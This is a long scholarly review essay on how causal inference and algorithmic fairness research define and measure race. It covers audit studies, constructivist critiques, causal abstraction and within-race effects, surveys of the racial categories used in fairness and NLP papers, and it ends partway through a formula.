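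Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first consider a causal diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the Pope's infallibility. Modularity implies that all Catholics could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass, and being Catholic would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is plainly wrong because Mass is part of what Catholicism is, a relation they call constitutive. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom similarly make up a water molecule. They do not cause it in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break, and removing one leaves something that is no longer water.

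Similarly, they argue, the belief that mathematics is for men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, the meaning of sex would have changed too, so the second equation might not stay the same. They add that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong only because of such patterns. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and unkind. But earlobes make no difference to anyone's schooling or career, so this is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. A "direct effect of sex" that excludes everything sex means in society would be no more objectionable than an effect of earlobes.

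This argument is more convincing about whole societies than about single decisions. Changing the sex on one application to the mathematics department would not alter what anyone thinks about women and mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that people can vary one feature of an individual, just as a Catholic can skip Mass, but they deny that this isolates the effect of the category. A defender of causal methods could stop claiming to isolate that effect and still ask whether admissions officers would treat the original and altered applications differently. The objection also requires distinguishing features that are part of a category from those that merely go with it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave open how to do so.

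### If neighbourhood and name are part of race

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) applies the argument to race. Her title refers to a television sketch, *White Like Me*, in which the comedian goes around New York disguised as a white man. Statisticians had long debated whether race can be a cause, since experimenters can't change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this debate missed the point, because researchers can get around this practical difficulty by using disguises or invented applicants. She objects that comparing two people who are identical except for race reduces race to the signs people use to recognize it, such as skin colour. Anyone who thinks race is a social product should reject that reduction.

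Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, recounts her example of a society of Royals and Non-Royals. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who reported that capes cause people to step off the pavement would miss that people are making way for Royals and that the cape only shows who is a Royal.

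Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes and condemns an act, as "cruel" does. A causal calculation alone can't establish discrimination. Investigators also need an account of what makes up the category and a moral theory of how institutions should treat people, given what the category is.

Lily Hu, the philosopher who wrote the Berkeley paper with Kohler-Hausmann, developed the account of race further in 2023 and called it "thick constructivism". In Leavitt's summary (*Which Effect of Race?*, 2026), a race consists of membership, which people assign by appearance and supposed ancestry, and the other attributes that membership makes more likely. If those attributes include living in a poor neighbourhood and having a police record, a researcher who tries to isolate race by comparing Black and white people with the same address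 and record removes part of race from the comparison.

### Names on résumés

Any theory of race as a cause has to make sense of audit studies, in which researchers send employers or landlords matched applicants who differ in apparent race. In the best-known one, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned typically Black or typically white names to résumés and sent them to employers. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, and that a better résumé helped applicants with white names more than it helped those with Black names.

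According to Weinberger, Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common for one race on birth certificates, then surveyed people about which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which disproportionately belonged to Black men but did not strike respondents as Black names. Almost everyone accepts that the study revealed racial discrimination, but people disagree about why changing only a name should count as testing the effect of race.

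### Perceived race as the cause

Jim Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that such studies change the decision-maker's perception of a person's race. This has become the usual view among social scientists. It avoids the problem of changing the person's race itself and fits the résumé study well, since employers could respond only to what they believed about an applicant.

Weinberger objects that the proposal ties discrimination to a particular decider and to the moment when that person first perceives race. Researchers can interpret a gap in callbacks without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee. An employer's perception of race also cannot replace race elsewhere in a causal model. If earlier discrimination kept an applicant out of good schools, the employer who reads her résumé today played no part in it.

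Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024, dated 2025 by many writers) raise a different objection in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They illustrate it with a society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who mutters and waves a stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell. Otherwise they see a woman talking to herself. The anthropologist can't claim to have varied only whether people perceive a witch, because the warts and hat also change what they perceive her doing.

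Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological experiments that suggest race works much the same way. People were more likely to interpret a push as violent when they thought a Black man had done it, and more likely to classify someone as white if he wore high-status clothes. Other studies found that typically Black names led people to make assumptions about class and criminal records. If these assumptions are part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for class and criminal record removes part of the effect under study.

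Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. Suppose researchers show prosecutors the files of a Black and a white arrestee, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Matching the files on location creates another difference, because prosecutors may find the Black arrestee's presence there unremarkable and the white arrestee's surprising. The same happens if neither man has previous arrests. Prosecutors might find that ordinary for the white man but unexpected for the Black man, because police stop Black men more often.

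Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reinterpret a 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the charges, prior arrests and other details matched. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging, and set aside discrimination by police at earlier stages. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination helped create what prosecutors perceive when they perceive race. Whether equal rates are fair depends on how prosecutors ought to interpret an arrest record that police may have produced unfairly. If prosecutors ought to discount such records, charging white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of arrests would not discriminate against white people.

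This doesn't invalidate the experiments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rewrite the usual formula so that each arrest record belongs to a racialized person, but a researcher would still show prosecutors the same files and calculate the same difference in charging rates. They object to how researchers interpret this difference. A researcher who reports it as "the effect of race" has assumed that people with matching files deserve equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend that assumption openly. They also say they don't dispute the conclusions of much existing work on discrimination, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

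### Race as a bundle of sticks

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow draw a more optimistic conclusion from the constructivist premise. In 2016 they described race as a bundle of sticks, such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. An experimenter can't change the whole bundle but can often change one element. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) recommend choosing an element that is relevant to the research question, changeable and closely tied to race. Surnames are a good example because 90% of Americans called Washington are Black, 98% of those called Yoder are white and 96% of those called Barajas are Hispanic.

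They also hope to reduce a problem with control variables. If race begins to affect people at conception, education, income and nearly everything else a researcher might control for are partly results of race, and controlling for them removes some of race's effect. This is less of a problem with a name on a résumé, because the experimenter assigns the name after the applicant's education has been filled in.

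The metaphor does not specify which sticks belong in the bundle or how they are connected. Weinberger points out that the résumé experimenters did more than change a name. They would have learned nothing about race by replacing Greg with Brad, and calling a name one of the sticks does not explain why they could learn something by replacing Greg with Jamal. Researchers also cannot add up the effects of separate sticks to get the effect of race, because an employer might ignore a name or an address alone but react to the two together. Sen and Wasow can accept this, as they recommend studying particular elements and call their solutions partial, but their approach does not show how much race matters overall.

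Mossé and colleagues report Kohler-Hausmann's further worry that changing one component of race, a "stick", could change the whole bundle. If researchers flooded a city with applications from men called Jamal, employers might revise their idea of who has that name. This effect matters for a policy that affects millions of people, but it matters little for an audit with a few thousand résumés.

### Signals of race

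Weinberger gives a more direct answer to the question about Greg and Jamal. The experimenter changes a signal of a category and leaves the category itself alone. In the résumé study, the category is race, the signal is the name and the outcome is a callback. The name is changed to what it would probably have been if the applicant's race had been different, so the employer receives the information that would normally come with another race. Replacing Greg with Brad fails because both names signal the same race.

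A social category can be distinct from the signals that reveal it. Weinberger compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay more for an original than for a near-perfect forgery for the purely social reason that people value originals more. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on the price, but could tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see what they offer. Likewise, giving a Non-Royal a cape and a stick would be a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals and Non-Royals differently, but it would not explain why Royals have privileges.

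The idea also covers studies in which nobody changes a signal on purpose. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police stops during the day and at night, assuming that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. If Black drivers make up a larger share of stops during the day than at night, officers are probably taking race into account.

Mossé and colleagues complain that Weinberger avoids the constructivist objection instead of answering it. To keep race separate from its signals, he has to treat names, universities, neighbourhoods and social class as signals of race, not as parts of it. Race then consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view the constructivists rejected. His account also has the odd consequence, which he acknowledges, that an employer who rejects a white applicant because he wrongly believes she is Black may not have racially discriminated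 against her.

A practical objection matters more for an audit than these do. The method works only if the signal carries information about race and nothing else that affects the decision. An employer who reads "Jamal" as both Black and poor might be reacting to either. A constructivist can say that assumptions about poverty are part of what race means to employers, so the study measured the right thing. A researcher who wants to separate race from class needs names that signal different races but the same class.

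### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues try to keep the constructivist account of race while still treating race as a cause. They think the problem comes from putting race and its constituents in the same causal model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail.

They explain it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model of the bird's behaviour includes crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, and another has only red and blue. An alignment is a rule that translates values in the detailed model into values in the simpler one. Here it turns crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue. The alignment is causally consistent if making a change in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the change in the simpler model. With this bird, changing crimson to cyan stops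 the pecking, and so does changing red to blue. If the bird pecked only at crimson, the alignment would not be consistent, and "red" would have no single effect.

A diagram can't sensibly include both "red" and "crimson" as separate variables, because an object can't stop being red and remain crimson. Mossé and colleagues similarly put appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position in a detailed model, and race in a simpler one. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them. A constructivist theory of race aligns the two models. Changing a person's race then means changing enough of these attributes for the alignment to assign the person a different race. An audit study tests the effect of race if changing Greg to Jamal on a résumé has the same effect as changing race in the simpler model.

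This answers the complaint that causal models can't represent a category together with its parts, but it leaves open several choices that are partly moral. Researchers have to decide which attributes belong in the alignment and what to do when different ways of changing race have different effects. Suppose that changing the name on a résumé lowers the callback rate by 4 points, while changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 10. Race then has no single effect, and researchers have to choose how to weight the two. Mossé and colleagues consider it an open question whether any plausible alignment of race is even roughly consistent from one setting to another.

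Researchers also have to decide whom to compare. In 2020 the US Supreme Court considered the case of Gerald Bostock, a gay man whose employer had fired him for his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that firing him was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An alignment can represent either comparison precisely, but it can't determine which is right.

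Mossé and colleagues distinguish between asking how an employer would have treated someone had she been of another race and asking how the employer would have treated her if race itself had a different meaning. Similarly, people might explain why a child may not watch *Game of Thrones* by saying that she is not an adult, or by saying that adults in her society supervise what children watch. Most experiments address the first question about race, but many constructivists care more about the second, which researchers cannot answer by changing a résumé.

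### Two effects from one experiment

Both sides had mostly assumed that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt, in July 2026, rejected that assumption. Consider again a prosecutor who reads a file. Let z be the arrestee's race (1 for Black, 0 for white), and let v be the rest of the file, such as the place of arrest and any earlier record. Write ȳ(z, v) for the average decision that prosecutors would make if they all received a file with that race and those details. The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white files with the same details and averages the differences:

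AEE = Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v)

The weights ρ(v) determine how much each set of details counts, and they are the same for both races. The within-race effect gives each race its own weights:

AEWR = Σ ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) q₀(v)

Here q₁ describes how often each set of details occurs among Black arrestees, and q₀ does the same for white arrestees. The result compares the typical file of a Black arrestee with that of a white arrestee. Researchers can also calculate mixed effects by holding some details fixed and letting others vary by race.

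Leavitt shows that one randomized experiment can provide all of these. The experimenter randomly assigns prosecutors files that cover every relevant combination of race and other details, then calculates the average decision for each combination. Each effect is a weighted average of these averages. The chance of receiving a given file must not depend on the prosecutor. If prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs received more Black files and also charged more people in general, the results would mix the prosecutors' habits with the effect of the file. But race can be correlated with the other details in the files. Researchers have called both kinds of dependence "confounding", but he argues that only the first threatens the validity of the inference. The second determines which effect they measure.

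He finds that researchers rarely treat this as a choice. He cites a review of conjoint experiments, which are surveys that randomly vary the features of a profile. Of the articles reviewed, 88% made every value of every feature equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their probabilities.

This is a good answer to the claim that causal inference can't accommodate a constructivist view of race. It works because Leavitt separates membership of a race, which he says rests on actual or presumed descent, from the attributes that go with membership. A white man arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white, so an experimenter can create his file. The separation is harder to make where language or social position helps determine who belongs to a group. Leavitt also leaves the researcher to decide which attributes go into v, a question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann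 left open too.

### A Spanish-language campaign speech

To show that the choice matters, Leavitt reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Marques Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a recorded speech by a fictional politician. The introduction called him either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was entirely in English, or it included two sentences in Spanish with either an American or a native accent. One actor recorded every version. Listeners rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, willingness to vote for him and a sense that he represented them.

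For the weights, Leavitt used the accents of real candidates for the US House of Representatives who had run advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. The table covers only the two versions of the speech that included Spanish:

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
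| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Common weight for both | 48% | 52% |

With the common weights, the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), so there is no sign that listeners preferred the Hispanic candidate. With separate weights, the Hispanic candidate scores 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 = 0.60 and the Anglo candidate 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.50, a within-race effect of 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward a Hispanic candidate who speaks Spanish the way Hispanic candidates usually do.

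The arithmetic is right, but his term for the finding, "coethnic preference", is generous. Listeners rated the native accent about 0.13 higher whichever candidate had it, so the whole effect comes from the accent. It is a preference for Hispanic candidates only if speaking Spanish like a native is part of being Hispanic, which is the point in dispute. The intervals also understate the uncertainty because they treat the weights as exact. The weights come from 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates, and the 4% of Anglos with a native accent is two people.

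The all-else-equal result of roughly zero also depends on leaving out the English speech. Zárate and colleagues found that listeners preferred the Hispanic candidate when he spoke only English, by about 0.12 based on Leavitt's figures. If the three versions of the speech were weighted equally, the all-else-equal effect would be about 0.04.

Leavitt also analysed the experiment in terms of perceived race, which Zárate and colleagues had recorded for each listener. He divided the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on the share of listeners who took the candidate to be Hispanic. Under certain assumptions, this gives the average effect of perceived race among listeners whose perception the label changed. In English the effect was 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20, and in Spanish he detected no effect. The English result may not be due to perceived race alone, because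 people in a separate survey rated the name Josué as more foreign and somewhat more working-class than typical white names.

The listeners' perceptions support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because changing a supposedly nonracial detail changed the race that people perceived. When Josh Martin spoke English, 8% of listeners thought he was Hispanic. When he spoke some Spanish with a native accent, 35% did, although he had been introduced as White.

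### Charging decisions in Brownsville and on the Upper East Side

A simplified version of the prosecutor example shows why the choice of effect matters. Suppose prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 30% of people arrested on the Upper East Side, a rich and mostly white part of Manhattan. Within each neighborhood, they charge Black and white arrestees at the same rate. Brownsville accounts for 80% of the Black arrestees and 20% of the white arrestees, and the Upper East Side accounts for the rest.

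The all-else-equal effect is 0, because race makes no difference in either place, whatever the weights. For the within-race effect, the charging rates are

Black arrestees: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

White arrestees: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

so the effect is 18 percentage points. Counterfactual fairness would side with the second figure if the causal diagram had an arrow from race to the place of arrest. Being Black would then raise the chance of an arrest in Brownsville by 60 points, and an arrest there raises the chance of a charge by 30 points, which again gives 18.

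Neither number measures discrimination until someone decides whether prosecutors may treat the two places differently. The 0 is good evidence that prosecutors aren't charging Black arrestees while letting white arrestees with the same file go. It doesn't rule out discrimination in how they treat the two places. If prosecutors are harsher in Brownsville because most people there are Black, they are discriminating against Black people, and the few white arrestees there suffer from it too. If they are harsher because the offences there are more serious, most people would accept at least part of the gap.

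A mixed effect can separate these explanations. Suppose half the arrests in Brownsville are for serious offences, against a quarter on the Upper East Side. Prosecutors charge 80% of serious and 40% of minor cases in Brownsville, and 60% and 20% on the Upper East Side, which gives the same overall rates of 60% and 30%. If we hold seriousness fixed and let the place vary by race, prosecutors charge 78% of Black and 67% of white arrestees in serious cases, and 35% and 23% in minor ones. The gap falls from 18 points to between 11 and 12, so seriousness accounts for roughly a third of it. The prosecutors would have to justify the rest. Leavitt describes health researchers who do this. They hold patients' medical needs fixed, because those justify different care, and let income vary, because it does not. In the prosecutors' case, an auditor should also check who decided which offences were serious,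 since police may have recorded similar conduct differently in the two places.

If a program made these recommendations, the auditor could test every combination directly without waiting for an experiment, because a program can process any file, including that of a white man in Brownsville with a long record. When one program handles every case and the weights come from the people it actually assesses, the within-race effect equals a familiar number, the gap in demographic parity.

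The auditor should report both the 0 and the 18, along with the charging rate for each race in each place and the share of each group that police arrested there, so that readers who disagree about the right comparison can make their own. Calling either figure "the effect of race" would hide the choice of comparison. The auditor should also ask the prosecutors why they charge twice as many people in Brownsville and report their answer, because the judgement about discrimination depends mostly on it. If the reason is an old instruction to pursue minor offences only there, the office could close part of the gap by withdrawing the instruction, without using anyone's race in a decision.

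## How researchers define race: counts from papers and datasets

Hanna and colleagues, like Benthall and Haynes, relied mostly on prominent examples when they accused fairness researchers of taking racial categories for granted. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) tested the accusation in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*. They examined 60 papers from the field's leading conference, now called FAccT, and recorded which racial categories each paper used and what reasons its authors gave.

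### Sixty papers and fourteen schemes

Abdu and colleagues began with every paper from the conference's first three years, 2018 to 2020. They kept those whose abstracts contained a word such as "fair", "bias", "discriminatory" or "parity" and whose text mentioned race or racism. They then removed papers that used these words in another sense, along with five abstracts too short to explain their categories. Abdu alone coded the remaining 60, marking each passage that described race or expressed a value such as accuracy or justice. Abdu started with codes drawn from earlier criticism of the field, added new ones during the reading, then went through every paper again with the full list.

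| How the paper represented race | Papers |
|---|---|
| No formal categories | 24 |
| Categories left for a later user to fill in | 12 |
| Black and white | 11 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |

The rows add up to more than 60 because some papers used several schemes. Of the 36 papers that had some formal notion of racial categories, 24 named specific categories, using 14 different schemes. All nine schemes with more than two races included Black and white people, but only seven included Hispanic people and five included Asian people. One paper used seven categories in one analysis, five in another and two in a third. Its authors did not explain the changes or say whether "Other" in the second analysis included the Asian and Hispanic people listed separately in the first.

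Only three of the 24 papers reported how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, another counted them as "other", and the third left them out. In the other 21, someone with a Black and a white parent could have been counted as Black, white, both or neither.

Thirteen of the 60 papers gave a reason for their scheme, including nine of the 24 with specific categories. Five cited the setting of the study, four earlier research, four the available data, four technical limits and three scientific standards such as consistency; some gave several reasons. One team combined race and ethnicity because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them that way. Another had no data on race or any similar trait, so it used the first binary variable in its dataset as a substitute. Results from such a substitute cannot show how an algorithm would affect a racial group,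 though they may be enough to show that it runs.

Some researchers merge racial groups that are too small to analyze separately. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, a 2024 audit of the COMPAS data, found only 32 Asian and 18 Native American defendants among 7,214. If half of 18 people receive a high score, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. The audit attributes the low accuracy for both groups to their size, but a small sample makes an estimate uncertain, not necessarily low. Merging the groups gives a more stable estimate but hides how the tool treats each one.

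### How far the count corrects the critics

Hanna and colleagues, and Benthall and Haynes, had stressed the influence of American anti-discrimination law, which treats race as one of several protected classes. Abdu and colleagues found race described this way in 27 of the 60 papers (45%), making it the most common description. A paper could count in more than one category. Twenty-five papers described racial groups by social status, for example as privileged or marginalized. Seventeen referred to minorities and majorities, and 17 called race "sensitive", a term that computer scientists use in privacy research for information people would not want to disclose. Only four treated race as a matter of personal identity.

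None of the papers used the exact categories of the US census. Abdu and colleagues conclude that computer science has influenced the field's categories as much as the law has. Some algorithms accept only two groups, and others become slow when they check many. Authors who want a method to work in any setting also have a reason to leave its groups undefined.

This corrects the earlier critics only in part. Matching the census exactly is a strict test, and a researcher who reduces government records to Black and white people still relies on the government's decisions about who is Black. The evidence for technical convenience is also partly indirect, because only four papers gave a technical reason. Abdu and colleagues infer the rest of the case from the popularity of two-group schemes, but they also note that slavery and segregation could explain why American researchers focus on Black and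 white people. Deciding between these explanations would require interviewing the authors, as Abdu and colleagues suggest, because counting what they wrote is not enough.

Only one person coded the papers, so we also don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. This hardly matters for the finding that 11 papers compared only Black and white people, which a reader can check quickly. It matters more for the 45%, because an author who writes "protected group" may have a legal theory of race in mind or may just be using the field's jargon.

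The critics' main complaint still holds, because 15 of the 24 papers that used specific racial categories gave no reason for choosing them, although fairness papers usually define fairness in detail. The 15 papers' results may still be correct, but checking this would require repeating their analyses with other categories.

### Fairness research as a race-making institution

Abdu and colleagues also argue that fairness research is becoming a race-making institution, as the state and the sciences have long been. The sociologist Hana Brown identified three things that shape how governments classify people by race: their standards of evidence, the records they have to keep, and their incentives. Abdu and colleagues see counterparts in research, where reviewers decide how much authors must explain, companies and agencies decide which data researchers can use, and authors have an incentive to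 report significant results.

They worry that this freedom lets people choose categories that hide discrimination. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Black | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Hispanic | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Asian | 200 | 170 | 85% |

If an auditor compares white with non-white applicants, both groups have a 70% approval rate and the lender passes, but comparing Black with white applicants shows a 20-point gap. Both calculations are correct, and three papers in the sample used the white/non-white scheme. Abdu and colleagues do not accuse anyone of choosing categories to hide a disparity. In a later summary of the study, Abdu (2023) gives the example of Louisiana's attempt to weaken Black voting power by classifying multiracial Black residents as non-Black.

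The 24 papers used 14 different schemes, whereas a census imposes one list on everyone. Abdu and colleagues could still argue that a conference acts as an institution, because it sets a norm when it lets authors choose categories without explaining them. They also found an early sign of a shared convention. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sorted faces by skin type in 2018, citing dermatologists, and two years later another team justified a similar choice by citing prior work, including the 2018 paper.

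But the study does not examine whether the racial categories in the conference papers were later used in decisions about loans or jobs. In Omi and Winant's terms, it documents how researchers interpret race without establishing how their work affects the distribution of resources. "Race-making" is therefore a reasonable warning about methods that banks and courts might adopt, but the 60 papers do not show that it has happened.

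### Names, tweets and photographs

Language datasets rarely have a race column, so researchers who use them have to get race from another source. For *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They found 165 papers that mentioned race or racism. They kept 79 after discarding those that did little more than mention it, such as 37 that used "racist" only as a label for abusive text.

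These papers contained 47 schemes for classifying people or text by race. Twenty compared only Black and white, which is 43% and close to the 11 of 24 papers in Abdu and colleagues' sample. Thirteen had four or more categories, often including "mixed", "other" or a space for people to write their own answer. The sources of the labels were as follows:

| Source of the racial label | Schemes |
|---|---|
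| Lists of first or last names | 11 |
| Explicit words such as "Black woman" | 10 |
| Language patterns in tweets, matched to census groups | 9 |
| People's own reports | 6 |
| Predictions by a program | 5 |
| External or public sources | 4 |
| Crowd workers' judgements | 2 |

People reported their own race in only six of the 47 schemes. Most of the tweets came from a collection whose creators had said it was not meant for inferring anyone's race.

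Field and colleagues traced the history of one list of names. In 1998, psychologists published names that introductory psychology students had judged more likely to belong to white or to Black Americans. In 2017, computer scientists used some of these names to test word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them. They dropped several Black names because these were too rare in their text. Six later papers reused the shortened list. None mentioned the dropped names, and there was little discussion of whether the students' impressions suited the new task. A model that treats the remaining names equally might still treat the rarer ones badly.

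Of the survey's 79 papers, 21 were about abusive language. Field and colleagues found none on race in machine translation, although an earlier survey had found eight papers on other kinds of bias in that area. They searched only for explicit terms, so they would have missed a paper that examined race under a heading such as "demographic differences". They defend this by saying that authors who use euphemisms are not engaging substantially with race.

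Race labels for photographs usually depend on what someone sees in a face. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined how the creators of image databases for facial analysis defined race and gender and assigned them to pictures. Abdu and colleagues cite it as evidence that researchers often fail to explain or justify their racial categories. This omission matters more in a database than in a single paper because everyone who uses the database to train or test a program inherits its labels.

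### From "racism" to "bias"

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, argues that fairness researchers have also changed how they talk about race. The essay uses Bonilla-Silva's account of colour-blind racism, in which people explain racial inequality in neutral-sounding terms. They may appeal to equal opportunity without mentioning who had opportunities before, attribute segregation to natural preferences, blame a group's culture, or concede that racism exists but deny that it still matters much.

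According to Watson-Daniels, similar moves change the questions that researchers ask. A discussion may begin with how to measure an algorithm's racial disparities and end with whether anyone may lawfully consider race. Intersectionality began as a legal idea about a kind of discrimination against Black women that courts had missed, but in fairness research it often becomes a problem of whether a computer can check every combination of race and sex. Watson-Daniels also sees a drift from the word "racism" to "bias", and asks authors to say "racism" when it is the only problem motivating their work.

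Watson-Daniels gives examples but does not count papers, so the essay cannot show how common such examples are. Abdu and colleagues come closest to testing the argument. They found that papers calling race a "sensitive attribute" often emphasized performance, and that the term rarely appeared in papers that emphasized justice. This fits Watson-Daniels's argument, but it may also be because a theorist whose method works for race, sex and age needs a general term. Watson-Daniels accepts "bias" in such cases. A better test would count how many papers that mention only racism in their introductions still use the word "racism" when they report their results.

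### Practice since 2020

Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that the conference became more self-critical after the years they studied. No one appears to have published a count of racial categories in later fairness papers, so it is unclear whether practice has improved.

The closest recent work is *Whose Safety?* (2026), a November study of titles and abstracts from ten research venues. It found 77 papers that named Black communities. Two AI models labelled the abstracts, and one author settled their disagreements. The count is a minimum because the labels missed indirect references to Black people, such as "dark-skinned patients", and the study did not check the body of the papers for race. It measures attention to Black communities but does not show which categories the 77 papers used or whether their authors explained them, so it cannot be compared with the earlier counts.

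Some papers still follow older practices in defining race. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), which tests AI models with questions about American social statistics, sorts people into Asian, Black, Hispanic and White. It omits "Multiple Races" and "Other", and counts Pacific Islanders as Asian, although the federal government separated the two groups in 1997. A few examples like this cannot establish a trend, but they help show how a choice of categories affects a study. Two other papers from 2025 describe their choices in enough detail to work out the effects.

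### Hispanic "regardless of their race"

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, used federal records from 2021 to compare five kinds of program for predicting mortgage decisions. Lenders report race and ethnicity in separate fields, as Directive 15 then recommended, but Samad and colleagues combined the two. They classified applicants as Hispanic if the first ethnicity on their record was Hispanic, "regardless of their race", and everyone else by the first race listed.

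Samad and colleagues classify a Black Puerto Rican applicant as Hispanic and not Black. They print their rule in full, and it keeps comparisons simple by putting each person in exactly one group. But their graphs of the trade-off between fairness and other goals include only Black and non-Hispanic white applicants, so they leave out Black Puerto Ricans. If lenders treat such applicants much as they treat other Black applicants, the graphs miss part of the discrimination against Black people.

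The two groups in the graphs make up 6.5% and 53.7% of the records. The graphs leave out about two records in five, including those of Hispanic applicants (9.2%), Asian applicants (6.2%) and applicants whose race is missing (23.6%). The coding rules have no category for multiracial people. A chart of the data shows one, but it contains only 0.03% of the records, compared with 10.2% of people in the 2020 census, so most multiracial applicants are presumably counted in the other groups.

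### "English" and "Jewish" names

Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2025), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, studied which computer scientists are central in their field's coauthor network. They needed to know the race of 5,670 professors at American universities, but only 820 answered a survey. The researchers therefore estimated race from names, and had students judge it from photographs when the names were not clear enough. They presented the work in 2026 at FAccT, the conference that Abdu and colleagues had examined.

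The programs that classify names use labels that differ from census races, such as "English" and "Jewish", both of which Barnes and colleagues converted to White. They converted one program's "Muslim" label to Middle Eastern or North African, which treats a religion as a race. They also assigned another program's "Greek" names to the same category and its "Caribbean" names to Latinx, although many people in the Caribbean are Black and speak English or French.

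Barnes and colleagues handled "English" separately because the programs were more likely to call a Black respondent's name English than to give it another white label. They accepted "English" from one program only at a confidence of at least 99%, the level at which it no longer misclassified any Black respondent. "Jewish" was harder to place. Some respondents whose names received that label had written "Jewish" on the survey and also ticked White, while others had ticked Middle Eastern or North African. Barnes and colleagues chose White but say that the other category would often be appropriate too.

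The result also depended on the order in which the procedure tried the labels. Barnes and colleagues tested every order and found 137 procedures that tied for most accurate, each matching the survey answers of 733 out of 797 people (92%). They chose among these on ethical grounds, picking a procedure meant to avoid labelling people white who did not identify that way. The version they print begins with Southeast Asian and Indian names, but it assigns White before it checks for Middle Eastern names.

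The procedure was less accurate for small groups than the overall 92% indicates. It identified white, East Asian and Indian professors well, but it often labelled Black and Middle Eastern professors as white. Barnes and colleagues count white, East Asian and Indian professors as the majority, because these groups dominate American computer science departments, and count everyone else as a minority. This suits the setting better than a standard list of American minorities would. They found that minority professors were less central in the network. Since the labelling errors move some minority professors into the majority, the true gap in centrality is probably larger than the one they report.

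Barnes and colleagues explain far more than most authors in Abdu and colleagues' sample. They publish their thresholds, conversion rules and survey questions, and they warn that the labels describe how society sees people, not how they identify. But for good privacy reasons, their public data exclude personal information such as names, so other researchers cannot reclassify the "Jewish" names and see whether the gap changes.

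## What changes when race is measured differently

In several datasets, researchers have given the same people two or more racial labels and compared the results. A new definition alters a measured gap only if it moves enough people between groups, and only if those people differ from the ones who stay. Suppose a lender approves a share m of a group's members, and a new definition moves a share s of them to another group. If the lender approved a share r of the people who moved, the group's approval rate changes by

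s / (1 − s) × (m − r)

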